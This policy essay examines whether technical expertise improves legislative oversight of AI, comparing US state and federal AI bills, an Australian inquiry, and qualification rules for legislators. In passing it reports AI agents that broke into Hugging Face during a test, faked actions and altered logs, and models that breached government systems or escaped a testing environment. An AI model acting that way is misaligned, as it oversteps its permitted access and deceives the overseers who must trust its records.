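Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he sees industry-funded and privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the technology industry for "brain power" that it could hire directly.

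Defenders of these ties usually argue that most people who really understand AI already work for the companies, which pay far more than Congress can. This is largely true of people who build the most capable models, but less true of people who can explain a safety test or draft a follow-up question. Those tasks take interactional expertise, which independent testers, academics and former employees often have. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. A committee could ask those experts how a chip works and ask someone else who should be allowed to buy it.

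A fellow's next job may matter as much as the funding. Britain encourages people in industry to spend a year working in the public sector. This gives the government recent knowledge, but people who expect to return to their company may avoid offending it. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay above the normal civil service limits, which makes it easier for experts to stay. Former insurance professionals in state legislatures backed bills that were only modestly more favorable to insurers than their colleagues' bills. If the effect for AI is similar, former employees would bias a committee slightly toward the industry without controlling it, and the value of their knowledge could easily outweigh that bias.

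### What keeps expertise independent

The atomic committee's clearest mistake was trying to both oversee and promote nuclear power. Its members knew enough to ask hard questions about safety but had little reason to. A committee on AI will face the same temptation to neglect safety if its leaders treat faster AI development as its main purpose. Congress could reduce the risk by assigning safety questions to members who are not responsible for promoting the industry.

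The independence of a committee's staff probably matters more than their number. The atomic committee had about 20 staff members, but they were closely allied with supporters of the nuclear navy, and the law let the committee borrow people from the agency it oversaw. An AI committee would be safer with permanent staff whose careers don't depend on developers, and with access to outside auditors. Zegart notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's main audit body, couldn't audit the CIA for more than 40 years, although about 1,000 of the office's employees had top secret clearances.

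The evidence for rotating members is weaker. Eight-year limits seem too short for a hard subject if members need four years to learn the basics, and they have not made the intelligence committees noticeably stricter. Rotating the chair isn't enough either, since the atomic committee alternated its chair between the House and the Senate from 1953 and stayed just as enthusiastic. It seems better to let knowledgeable members stay and to add some newcomers from districts without a stake in the industry.

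Rival committees can catch problems that a committee friendly to the agency ignores. The atomic committee was hardest to challenge while it controlled both the legislation and the classified information, and it lost power once others could examine civilian nuclear power. But Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that extra overseers can make oversight worse, because each leaves the work to the others and agencies seek out the friendliest one. The satellite program supports his argument. Several congressional committees already have jurisdiction over AI, so adding another would probably help less than giving two of them the same evidence and making one clearly responsible for acting on it.

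Disclosing interests takes little effort, and as the invented example above shows, a chamber can allow for a bias only if it knows about it. Members, staff, fellows and expert advisers could declare who pays them now, who paid them recently and what job they have agreed to take next. But disclosure would have done little about the atomic committee's bias, because its members never hid their enthusiasm for nuclear power.

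## What has members' technical knowledge changed in AI lawmaking so far?

Laws on advanced AI are too recent for a study like Zegart's of the intelligence committees, but a few attempts at legislation can already be compared. Legislators with computing degrees led some of these attempts, and legislators without such degrees led others.

| Measure | Who led it | Their training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
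| California's SB 1047 (2024) | State senator Scott Wiener | Law | The governor vetoed it |
| House AI Task Force report (December 2024) | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu | Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, Lieu a degree in computer science | 89 recommendations to Congress |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Wiener | Law | Became law in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes | Bores has a master's degree in computer science, Gounardes a law degree | Became law in December 2025 |
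| Utah's HB 286 (2026) | State representative Doug Fiefia | Technology sales | Died in the state Senate |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026), later the FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan | Obernolte as above; Trahan is a former technology executive | Still before Congress at the start of December 2026 |

One of the two bills with a computing graduate among their sponsors has become law, as has one of the other three. A single veto or signature would reverse which group has the higher rate, so the bills' contents and how they changed are more informative than how many became law.

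### The House AI Task Force

House leaders of both parties set up the 24-member task force in February 2024. Obernolte, the chair, studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology and AI at UCLA, and started a video game company. According to TRT World, he is one of the people colleagues go to with questions about AI. If trained members can influence a legislature by explaining a subject to it, this group had a good chance of doing so.

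Members of the House AI task force met more than 100 experts and produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). They adopted the recommendations unanimously, but NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* questioned whether any would reach the president's desk.

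Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the task force's 89 recommendations have become law. Don Beyer, the representative who went back to university to study machine learning, told a conference in early 2026 that Congress had made little progress since the task force, apart from the Take It Down Act, according to MeriTalk. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Ted Cruz, a lawyer, introduced it before the task force reported, so it did not result from the report. Congress may have passed some of the recommendations inside larger bills, and agencies may have acted on others without a new law, so Beyer's judgment is only a rough guide.

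None of the report's 15 chapters deals mainly with loss of control. Eighteen months later, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft law that listed a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks. Obernolte had the same degree both times, so something else must have changed what he worked on, perhaps the newer models or the state laws that the draft would have overridden.

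### One lawyer, two bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued if a violation caused serious harm. Wiener had technical help from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's official backers.

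Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then turned to a working group of outside experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads a foreign-policy institute. In their final report, published in June 2025, they favored more disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment.

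Wiener put the first three into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, a feature Newsom had criticized a year earlier, so his technical objection probably wasn't decisive by itself. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or mandatory audits, and it faced less resistance from companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

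This pair of cases is the most informative because the sponsor, his training and the governor were the same both times, so the sponsor's knowledge can't explain the different results. The working group may have given Newsom confidence in the second bill, but that bill also imposed lighter duties, so it's impossible to say how much the group's advice contributed.

In New York, Bores had a better technical education than Wiener and had worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company. The RAISE Act, which he and Gounardes got through the legislature in June 2025, contains one clause that looks like the work of someone who knows the field. Developers can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and give it much of the large model's ability. A law that covers only expensive models would miss the copy. As passed by the legislature, the act also covered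 a distilled copy of a covered model if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. An adviser could have suggested this to a lawyer, though, and the clause alone doesn't show that Bores wrote it.

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Bores could shape the bill's technical content, but Hochul had more influence over how strict its requirements would be.

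### One threshold in six texts

All six texts treat a model as dangerous enough to regulate if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it. President Biden had used the same figure in an executive order in October 2023.

| Text | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled copy |
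| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, counting later training | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Utah's HB 286 | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties from $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | More than 10²⁶, counting later training | Covers developers above $50 million in yearly revenue, with a higher tier above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶, counting later training | Higher tiers at $1 billion and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, if revenue also exceeds $50 million and $5 billion |

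Engineers usually estimate the calculations for a language model's main training run with a rule of thumb:

Calculations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, and tokens are the pieces of text, about the length of a short word, that the model learns from. For a model with 600 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens, the main training run needs 6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is just under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ calculations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold.

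It therefore matters whether the law counts that second stage, especially as developers put more of their computing power into it. Wiener's SB 53 counts it, along with other changes a developer makes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) counts it too, in almost the same words. Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, appears either to have followed the wording of Wiener, a lawyer, or to have taken it from the same advisers.

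Experts see several weaknesses in the computing-power threshold. The California working group considered computing power the most useful cost measure, but thought it worked best combined with other measures. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 will take an eighth as many in 2029, and the law would not cover a model trained with that amount.

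A regulator could deal with this by lowering the threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act a new Commerce Department official could only raise it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The official might need to raise it because more small companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. But if a cheap model proved dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the definition from 2027, whereas SB 53 only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

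The revenue tests leave a different gap, because revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit but is a poor guide to what its model can do. A company could raise $3 billion from investors, spend it all on training and sell nothing. Under the June draft, it wouldn't count as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. The July bill improves on this by requiring the company to publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents, but it would still be exempt from the annual audit because it has no revenue.

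### What seven weeks of comments changed

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released a 269-page draft for comment on 4 June 2026. They split it into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the safety rules into the separate FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Comparing the two texts shows which technical problems the sponsors fixed in those seven weeks.

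The definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, improved most. The draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users regularly trick chatbots into answering questions that they should refuse, and every such trick is a failure of a safety measure. Taken literally, the draft would have buried the few serious reports under thousands of trivial ones. The July bill instead asks for reports of:

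- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or unauthorized access to them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item has an exception that takes some technical knowledge to understand. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them, and it makes little sense to report every result as an emergency. SB 53 therefore leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. In its summary, Trahan's office shortens the exception to "outside a designed evaluation", which could be read much more broadly. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and they faked some of their actions and altered log files, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan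 Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. SB 53's exception wouldn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception, but a company could claim that the shorter version did. The attack would probably count as loss of control anyway, but a member who reads only the summary would not know to ask which evaluations the exception covers.

A second definition stayed much the same, and it has a more basic problem. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and the disaster people fear would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if:

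probability of the disaster × $1 trillion < $50 billion

So the auditor has to decide whether the probability is above or below 5%, and no existing test of an AI model can settle that. METR couldn't even give a robust figure for how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish, which is much easier to measure. The developer also hires the auditor, and both would have good reason to settle on a low number. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors are independent, but it doesn't address the lack of an adequate test.

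The July bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and the secretary must justify the order if the developer contests it. The June draft's outline includes no similar power.

Nobody outside the negotiations can know whether Obernolte's training led to the improvements or whether compromise with other members caused the remaining faults. The sponsors had asked companies, researchers and the public for comments, so an outsider may well have pointed out the problem with trivial incidents. A trained sponsor would presumably understand such a comment faster, but that advantage is hard to observe.

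Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This is one of the more technical ideas in these bills, and it comes from the sponsor without an AI degree. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

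### Party control, lobbying and timing

Several things besides knowledge could explain which of these bills became law, most obviously party control. Democrats held the legislature and the governor's office in California and New York, while Republicans ran Congress under a president who called the fear that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to move AI bills quickly. The group included Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer, who may know more about computing than any other three members of the House. But Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the floor, had said that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). By mid-September none of the 11 bills had come up for a vote, although those assigned to the House Science Committee had cleared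 it in July.

Party alone doesn't explain why Utah's bill failed. Fiefia is a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia had worked in sales at Google and Workday, a business software company. His bill used the same threshold as the others, so its technical content can hardly have been the reason it failed.

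Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the federal draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. Much of it concerned a preemption clause, which would override state laws for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the clause turned "the current floor" on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, according to Roll Call (2026). In November Trahan published a new outline that lets stricter state laws stand. The advertisements may have helped, but her party had also just won the House and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

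It's harder to tell whether lobbyists supplied the FRONTIER Act's wording. The bill's threshold for emergency power is about the same as the one in the industry draft that the Federation of American Scientists warned about, $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. But California's SB 53 already used those two figures to define catastrophic risk, so the figures in both drafts could have come from there.

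Timing probably also mattered a great deal. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, introduced the FRONTIER Act in a release from Lori Trahan's office by pointing out that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". The incident may explain the bill's emergency power, and it gave members who had never read a technical paper a reason to care. It can't have inspired the bill, since most of the text was already in the June draft.

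Technical knowledge also doesn't determine which side a member takes. Obernolte wrote preemption into the draft because he wants one national standard. Beyer, who has also studied AI, said earlier in the year that it was "irresponsible not to let the states try" until Congress passes substantive legislation. They disagree about how much to trust state legislatures, which more technical training wouldn't resolve.

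There is some evidence that Obernolte's reputation helps across party lines. In September Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said, "We need to get Jay's legislation done." The Rutgers researchers would hope to see a trained legislator get this kind of support from the other party, though colleagues who rely on Obernolte may also repeat his mistakes.

These cases show that a sponsor can produce a workable AI law without a technical degree, as Wiener did, and that such a degree isn't enough to get a law passed. They can't show whether technical training helps a little. Studying more bills of the same kind would add less evidence than their number suggests, because the texts borrow heavily from each other. The six uses of the 10²⁶ threshold, for example, are closer to one decision than to six independent ones.

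### What Australian legislators asked OpenAI

Legislators also had to question the companies after the incidents of 2026. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October, though a city council has little power over how developers train their models. The next day a committee of 12 Australian MPs and senators heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in Sydney.

On 18 June, one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

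Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The table lists the main answers from that article and from KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, along with follow-up questions that appear in neither.

| Subject | What the company said | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Late notice | Staff treated the breach as a technical matter, which was "not good enough" | Who decided to wait, and did lawyers take part? |
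| Harm | The model reached no personal health records | Has anyone outside OpenAI checked the logs? |
| Other breaches | OpenAI is reviewing its tests back to November 2025 | Why start there? |
| New safeguards | Real-time monitoring raises an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't | How many breaches does the alarm miss, and does it stop the model? |
| Anthropic's record | A search of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" found no Australian breach | How many known breaches would the search have found? |
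| Future rules | OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure | Within how many hours, counted from when? |

News stories leave out most of a hearing, so members may have asked some of these questions. The only question KBC reports directly was why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. Asking it took no scientific training, and it was a good question, because Kwon conceded the point and said the company would now notify people even before it fully understands a breach. But he had opened with an apology and brought a list of new measures, so OpenAI may have planned most of the concessions in advance.

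The answer on monitoring deserved more attention. As proof of progress, Kwon said OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which is far better than 84 days. But this also means that a model had broken into another government system a week before the hearing, when the new precautions were supposedly in place. A member doesn't need to know how the monitoring works to see that real-time alerts are of limited use if the model has already got in.

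Anthropic's answer is harder to test. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." The number of transcripts shows how widely the company looked, but members also needed to know how well. Suppose there had been three breaches, and that the search catches each one with probability d, independently of the others. Then:

Probability of finding none = (1 − d)³

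If the search catches 90% of breaches, the chance of missing all three is one in 1,000, and Orr's answer is strong evidence that there were none. If it catches 30%, the chance is 34%, and his answer is much weaker evidence. Anthropic could estimate d by planting fake breaches among the transcripts and counting how many its search finds. A committee could ask for that number in writing, and an adviser could draft the request in a few minutes.

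## Would a qualification requirement be lawful and democratic?

The Australian legislators could have learned more from Anthropic's answer if they had known a little statistics. This makes it tempting to require some technical knowledge of anyone who questions AI companies. A qualification requirement is a rule that a person must have stated training, experience or independence to hold a seat. It could apply to three kinds of seat:

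- A seat in the legislature. For example, nobody could run for Congress without a science degree.
- A seat on a committee. At least two members of the House Science Committee might need experience in computing.
- An appointed adviser's post. Everyone on an expert panel might need to have tested AI models.

Requiring candidates to have scientific qualifications would limit whom voters can elect. Requiring them for committee members would limit only how a chamber assigns members whom voters have already elected, and a requirement for advisers would apply to people who do not vote on laws. An objection to one of these requirements may therefore have little force against the others.

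### What the US Constitution allows

In November 1966 voters in New York elected Adam Clayton Powell Jr. to the House of Representatives, and the House refused to seat him. A House subcommittee had investigated spending by the Committee on Education and Labor, which he chaired. Powell sued. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in Oregon State University's *Legislative Powers*, the House had found that he met the Constitution's requirements of age, citizenship and residence.

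The Court ruled for Powell in 1969 by eight votes to one, according to the encyclopedia entry *Powell v. McCormack 395 U.S. 486 (1969)*. Under the ruling, as summarized on Justia, a legal reference site, the House may judge only the qualifications that the Constitution expressly sets out. Neither chamber could therefore turn away a newly elected member for lacking a science degree.

The states can't add such a rule either. In 1992 Arkansas voters approved a limit that kept candidates for Congress off the ballot once they had served three terms in the House or two in the Senate. The Supreme Court struck it down in *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), by five votes to four. Arkansas argued that it had only regulated the ballot, since voters could still write in a candidate's name, but the majority saw the limit as an indirect way of adding a qualification. The dissenters thought the Constitution's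 silence left the question to the states and their people. After these two cases, a degree requirement for Congress would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. The rulings don't cover state legislatures, whose qualifications come mostly from state constitutions.

Committees are different because voters don't elect anyone to them. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules of procedure, and the House already uses this power to decide who sits on which committee. Its intelligence committee must include at least one member from each of the committees on appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and the judiciary. Its budget committee must include five members from the appropriations committee and five from the tax-writing committee. The House wanted these committees to include people who knew related work.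 But the rules are based only on what members do inside Congress, so a rule about their earlier training would go further.

Requiring technical experience for some committee seats would probably be lawful. In *United States v. Ballin* (1892), the Supreme Court said that a chamber's rules must not violate fundamental rights and must be reasonably related to their purpose. Reserving a few seats on an AI committee for members with technical experience seems to pass that test. Judges are also reluctant to intervene. When House Republicans sued Democrats in the early 1980s for giving them too few committee seats, a federal appeals court declined to order a remedy. The House adopts its rules by majority vote at the start of each Congress, so it could add a committee requirement on 3 January 2027 without anyone else's consent.

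Qualification rules for advisers face even less of a legal obstacle, since laws often set professional requirements for appointed posts, as the AI Act does for the EU's scientific panel.

European courts have been more willing than American ones to accept a test for candidates. Latvia once required parliamentary candidates to speak Latvian well, and officials struck Ingrīda Podkolzina off the list after an examiner retested her, although she had a valid language certificate. In *Podkolzina v. Latvia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the aim of having members who understood parliament's working language, but ruled for her because one examiner had so much discretion and the procedure lacked basic safeguards. A test of scientific literacy would raise the same concern about the examiner's discretion, and it would be harder to defend because a member can follow most debates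 without knowing statistics but not without knowing the language.

### Degree rules in Pakistan, Bhutan and Kenya

Several places have tried educational rules for candidates, and these are the main cases:

| Place | Minimum education | People affected | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2002 | University degree | 97% of the population | Supreme Court struck it down in 2008 |
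| Bhutan, 2008 | University degree | More than 100 of the 150 members of the old assembly | Election commission added a work requirement in 2022 |
| Kenya, 2017 law | University degree | About 96.5% of the population | High Court struck it down in 2022 |
| Rajasthan, India, 2015 | 5, 8 or 10 years of school, for village and district councils | About 60% of sitting officials | State ended it in 2019 |
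| Haryana, India, 2015 | 5, 8 or 10 years of school, for village and district councils | At least 68% of rural women from the lowest castes | Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 |

The best evidence is about Pakistan's rule. General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup, announced it in June 2002, four months before an election. He promised a more efficient and less corrupt legislature. According to *Do barriers to candidacy reduce political competition?* (Afzal, 2013), the rule barred 60 of the 207 members elected in 1997 from running again.

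Afzal instead tested whether elections became less competitive. She compared how results changed between 1997 and 2002 in two groups of constituencies, those whose member could no longer run and all others.

- Across all the affected constituencies, she found no statistically significant effect. The winner's share of the vote was about 4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and about one fewer candidate ran, but chance could explain both.
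- Where the barred member came from a small party, competition fell sharply. Compared with places where a large party had lost its member, the winner's share was 19 points higher and five fewer candidates ran.
- Where the barred member had won easily, competition increased. For every extra 10 points in that member's 1997 winning margin, the new winner's share was 9 points lower.

Literacy mattered too. Afzal's estimates imply roughly this relationship:

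Change in the winner's vote share, in percentage points = 31 − 0.7 × literacy rate in percent

In a constituency where 20% of people could read, the winner's vote share rose by about 17 points. In one where 44% could, close to the national average, it hardly changed. Afzal's explanation is that small parties and poorly educated areas had few graduates to put forward, while the removal of a dominant politician encouraged others to run. She presents these contrasts as descriptive, not as proof of their causes.

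The rule also gave power to the people who decided which degrees counted. The country's university commission generally accepted Islamic degrees. Such a degree was the highest qualification of 40% of the legislators elected for an alliance of religious parties, compared with about 4% of other legislators. The alliance won 45 of 272 seats in 2002. In 1997, one of its member parties had won two seats and the others had won none. Anger about the American war in Afghanistan also helped the alliance, so the degree rule explains only part of the gain.

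Afzal found little sign of fake degrees in 2002, when candidates had no time to get them, but several allegations after the 2008 election proved true. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that one member resigned when he couldn't prove his qualification. In April 2008, after Musharraf had lost power, the Supreme Court struck down the degree requirement for violating equality and freedom of association. A senator's 2024 bill would require a degree for high office. Business Recorder opposes the bill and describes such rules as a way to exclude "inconvenient political actors".

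Afzal knew of no other country with such a rule, but Bhutan adopted one for its first parliamentary elections in 2008. DNA's *Only graduates for Bhutan's parliament* reported that it barred more than two-thirds of the existing, unelected assembly. Only about 42% of Bhutanese could read at the time. A priest quoted in AsiaNews' *Only university graduates to run for office in Bhutan's first 'democratic' elections* thought the rule would produce capable members but also let the elite dominate parliament.

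The degree can be in any subject, according to guidelines from the Election Commission of Bhutan (2017), so the rule doesn't require scientific training. In 2022 the commission added a requirement of five years' professional experience for the lower house and ten for the upper house, according to the Youth Democracy Cohort, which works on young people's political rights. The commission's *Rules on Elections Conduct in the Kingdom of Bhutan, 2022* (2022) states that the aim was for candidates to have "suitable experience". Someone who graduates at 22 and starts work at once must now wait until 32 to run for the upper house, although the legal minimum age is 25. Nobody seems to have measured whether either requirement improved Bhutan's laws.

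In Kenya, Justice Anthony Mrima stopped a similar rule requiring election candidates to have a university degree. Pulse Kenya's *Inside court ruling which ordered university degree not required for election aspirants* reports that only 3.5% of Kenyans had a degree, and a quarter of them lived in Nairobi. Mrima found that some constituencies might have no eligible local candidate. He also objected that Parliament had ignored less restrictive ways of showing competence, such as official recognition of work experience.

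The National Assembly has voted to keep the requirement anyway, but a Senate committee wants to scrap it, according to Radio Generation's *Senate, MPs clash over degree requirement ahead of 2027 polls*. The senators argue that a state may not demand more education of candidates than it must provide to every child. Other countries could adopt the same limit, which would rule out requiring a science degree.

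These rules are limited evidence of how a qualification requirement would affect AI oversight. Nearly all members of the US Congress already have a degree, so Pakistan's rule would change almost nothing there. A rule that did change who could question AI developers would have to require particular subjects or skills, and none of these countries has tried that.

### Schooling rules for Indian village councils

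In 2015, the northern Indian state of Haryana set a lower minimum for local council candidates only. Most male candidates had to have passed the exam at the end of the tenth year of school. Women and candidates from the scheduled castes, the groups at the bottom of the caste system, needed eight years of school. Women from the scheduled castes needed five if they were running for an ordinary seat on a village council.

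India's Supreme Court upheld the law that December. In *Rajbala & Others Versus State of Haryana & Others*, Justice Chelameswar reasoned that a village council's many duties, such as monitoring pensions, give the state a legitimate reason to want educated members. He noted that the Constitution already bars some groups, including people who are legally insolvent, from other offices. He also reasoned that if the law may exclude a group at all, the group's size doesn't matter unless the exclusion makes elections impossible.

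The schooling requirement disqualified many people. The state claimed that 57% of rural adults could still run, but that figure included people who had finished only primary school, and most candidates needed more than that. The court accepted that at least 68% of women and 41% of men from the scheduled castes had lost the right to run. An estimate quoted in The Hindu's *After Rajasthan, Haryana sets norms for panchayat election contestants* put those figures at 83% for women and 71% for men.

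The third step is the weakest. Few people are insolvent, so barring them from running leaves voters with nearly as much choice. A law that bars most possible candidates also changes the election's purpose, because it settles in advance much of what voters would otherwise decide. The Kenyan judge treated the number of people excluded as central for that reason.

Jaffrelot (2016), in *Laws Prescribing Educational Qualifications for Contesting Elections Are Undemocratic*, asks why India requires schooling of village councillors but not of members of parliament, whose work is more complex. This may be because members of parliament would have had to impose the rule on themselves. He also quotes B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and had several doctorates. In 1928 Ambedkar called it a mistake to believe that "an illiterate person is necessarily an unintelligent person",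 and doubted that educated people from the upper castes would use their learning to help the lower ones.

Half of Haryana's sitting councillors dropped out before the next election, according to NDTV's *Education and Panchayati Raj*. One of those barred was Ashubi Khan, a village head whose council had seven illiterate women and three literate men. BOOM's *Why Ashubi Khan's Pioneering Run Ends Today* credits them with a decade of successful work. The state never showed that councils without schooling did worse, though one good council doesn't prove that schooling is useless.

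Families also got around the education rule in neighbouring Rajasthan. At least 47% of women there couldn't run, according to IndiaSpend's *60% Of Rajasthan's Elected Officials Face Re-Election Ban*. Some men who wanted to stay in charge had educated relatives elected in their place. The Caravan's *What the Ground Reality of the Panchayati Raj Act in Rajasthan* describes a village whose elected head was a graduate, but neighbours said she stayed at home while her father-in-law governed. In 2019, Rajasthan's legislators passed bills to end the rule, according to Drishti IAS's *Rajasthan to Scrap Education Criterion* (2019). Haryana still has an education rule, according to Zee News' *Why is it difficult to become village head than MLA or MP?*

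A committee could have a milder version of the same problem. If party leaders need someone with a computing degree to fill a reserved seat, they can choose a member who will read out the questions they supply.

### Ireland's Senate panels

Ireland requires knowledge of a field instead of a degree. Its Senate has 60 members, and 43 of them come from five panels of candidates who, under the constitution, must have "knowledge and practical experience" of particular areas:

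| Panel | Seats |
|---|---|
| Language, culture, literature, art and education | 5 |
| Agriculture and fisheries | 11 |
| Labour | 11 |
| Industry and commerce, including engineering | 9 |
| Public administration and social services | 7 |

The prime minister nominates another 11 senators, and graduates elect the remaining six. An official checks whether each panel candidate qualifies, and a senior judge settles doubtful cases.

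This is closer than any degree rule to what Collins and Evans mean by expertise, because a farmer can qualify through farming. It also excludes few people, since almost any career fits one of the panels. But only members of both houses of parliament and local councillors, about 1,200 politicians in all, vote for the panels. They vote mostly for candidates from their own parties, and an experienced party politician can usually find a panel to join. Critics have long complained that the Senate filled with party politicians instead of specialists.

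The Irish system shows that a democracy can require experience of candidates for an elected chamber without excluding most citizens. It probably works as a democratic compromise partly because the Senate can delay most bills but not block them, and the lower house, which has no such requirement, chooses the government. The example is less encouraging for AI oversight, because a rule loose enough to be fair to nearly everyone did little to change who won.

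### Does knowledge give anyone a right to rule?

John Stuart Mill thought large assemblies were bad at writing laws. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed that an appointed commission, no larger than a cabinet, draft every bill. Parliament could ask for a bill, pass it, reject it or send it back with objections, but not rewrite it. Elected members would decide what the country wanted and rely on the commission's few skilled members for the knowledge needed to write the laws.

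Mill's proposal supports qualifications for appointed drafters but gives almost no support to qualifications for the members who question AI companies. He thought the proper job of an elected assembly was "to watch and control the government", and for that job he wanted every interest and opinion in the country to have a voice. He separately proposed extra votes for educated people, but that would not restrict who may become a member.

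Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, makes the stronger claim in *Against Democracy* (2016) that high-stakes decisions should come from competent people who decide in a competent way, because others have to live with the results. If a jury convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, or out of dislike, the defendant can fairly object to the verdict even if it happens to be right. Brennan argues that citizens have the same complaint about political decisions made in these ways. He discusses several alternatives to equal votes for all, including an exam for voters and a council whose members pass a difficult exam and can veto laws but not make them.

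If Brennan is right, his argument could justify all three qualification rules, since AI laws and failures of AI oversight can harm people who never agreed to the risk. But the argument depends on having a test that separates the competent from the incompetent. A science degree is a doubtful test, because studies of scientifically trained politicians have found little clear evidence that they do better. A good exam would also be hard to design. MPs did no better than chance on the Royal Statistical Society's question about virus tests, so if the House of Commons had used that question in an exam, it might have selected people who had only guessed correctly.

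In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. A passenger who is a doctor may know best what everyone on a train should eat, but the other passengers have no duty to obey. Estlund argues that authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and that they will reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He adds that an educated group may share biases that researchers can't identify or correct for, and that these could cancel out the benefit of its education, which was also Ambedkar's worry about the upper castes.

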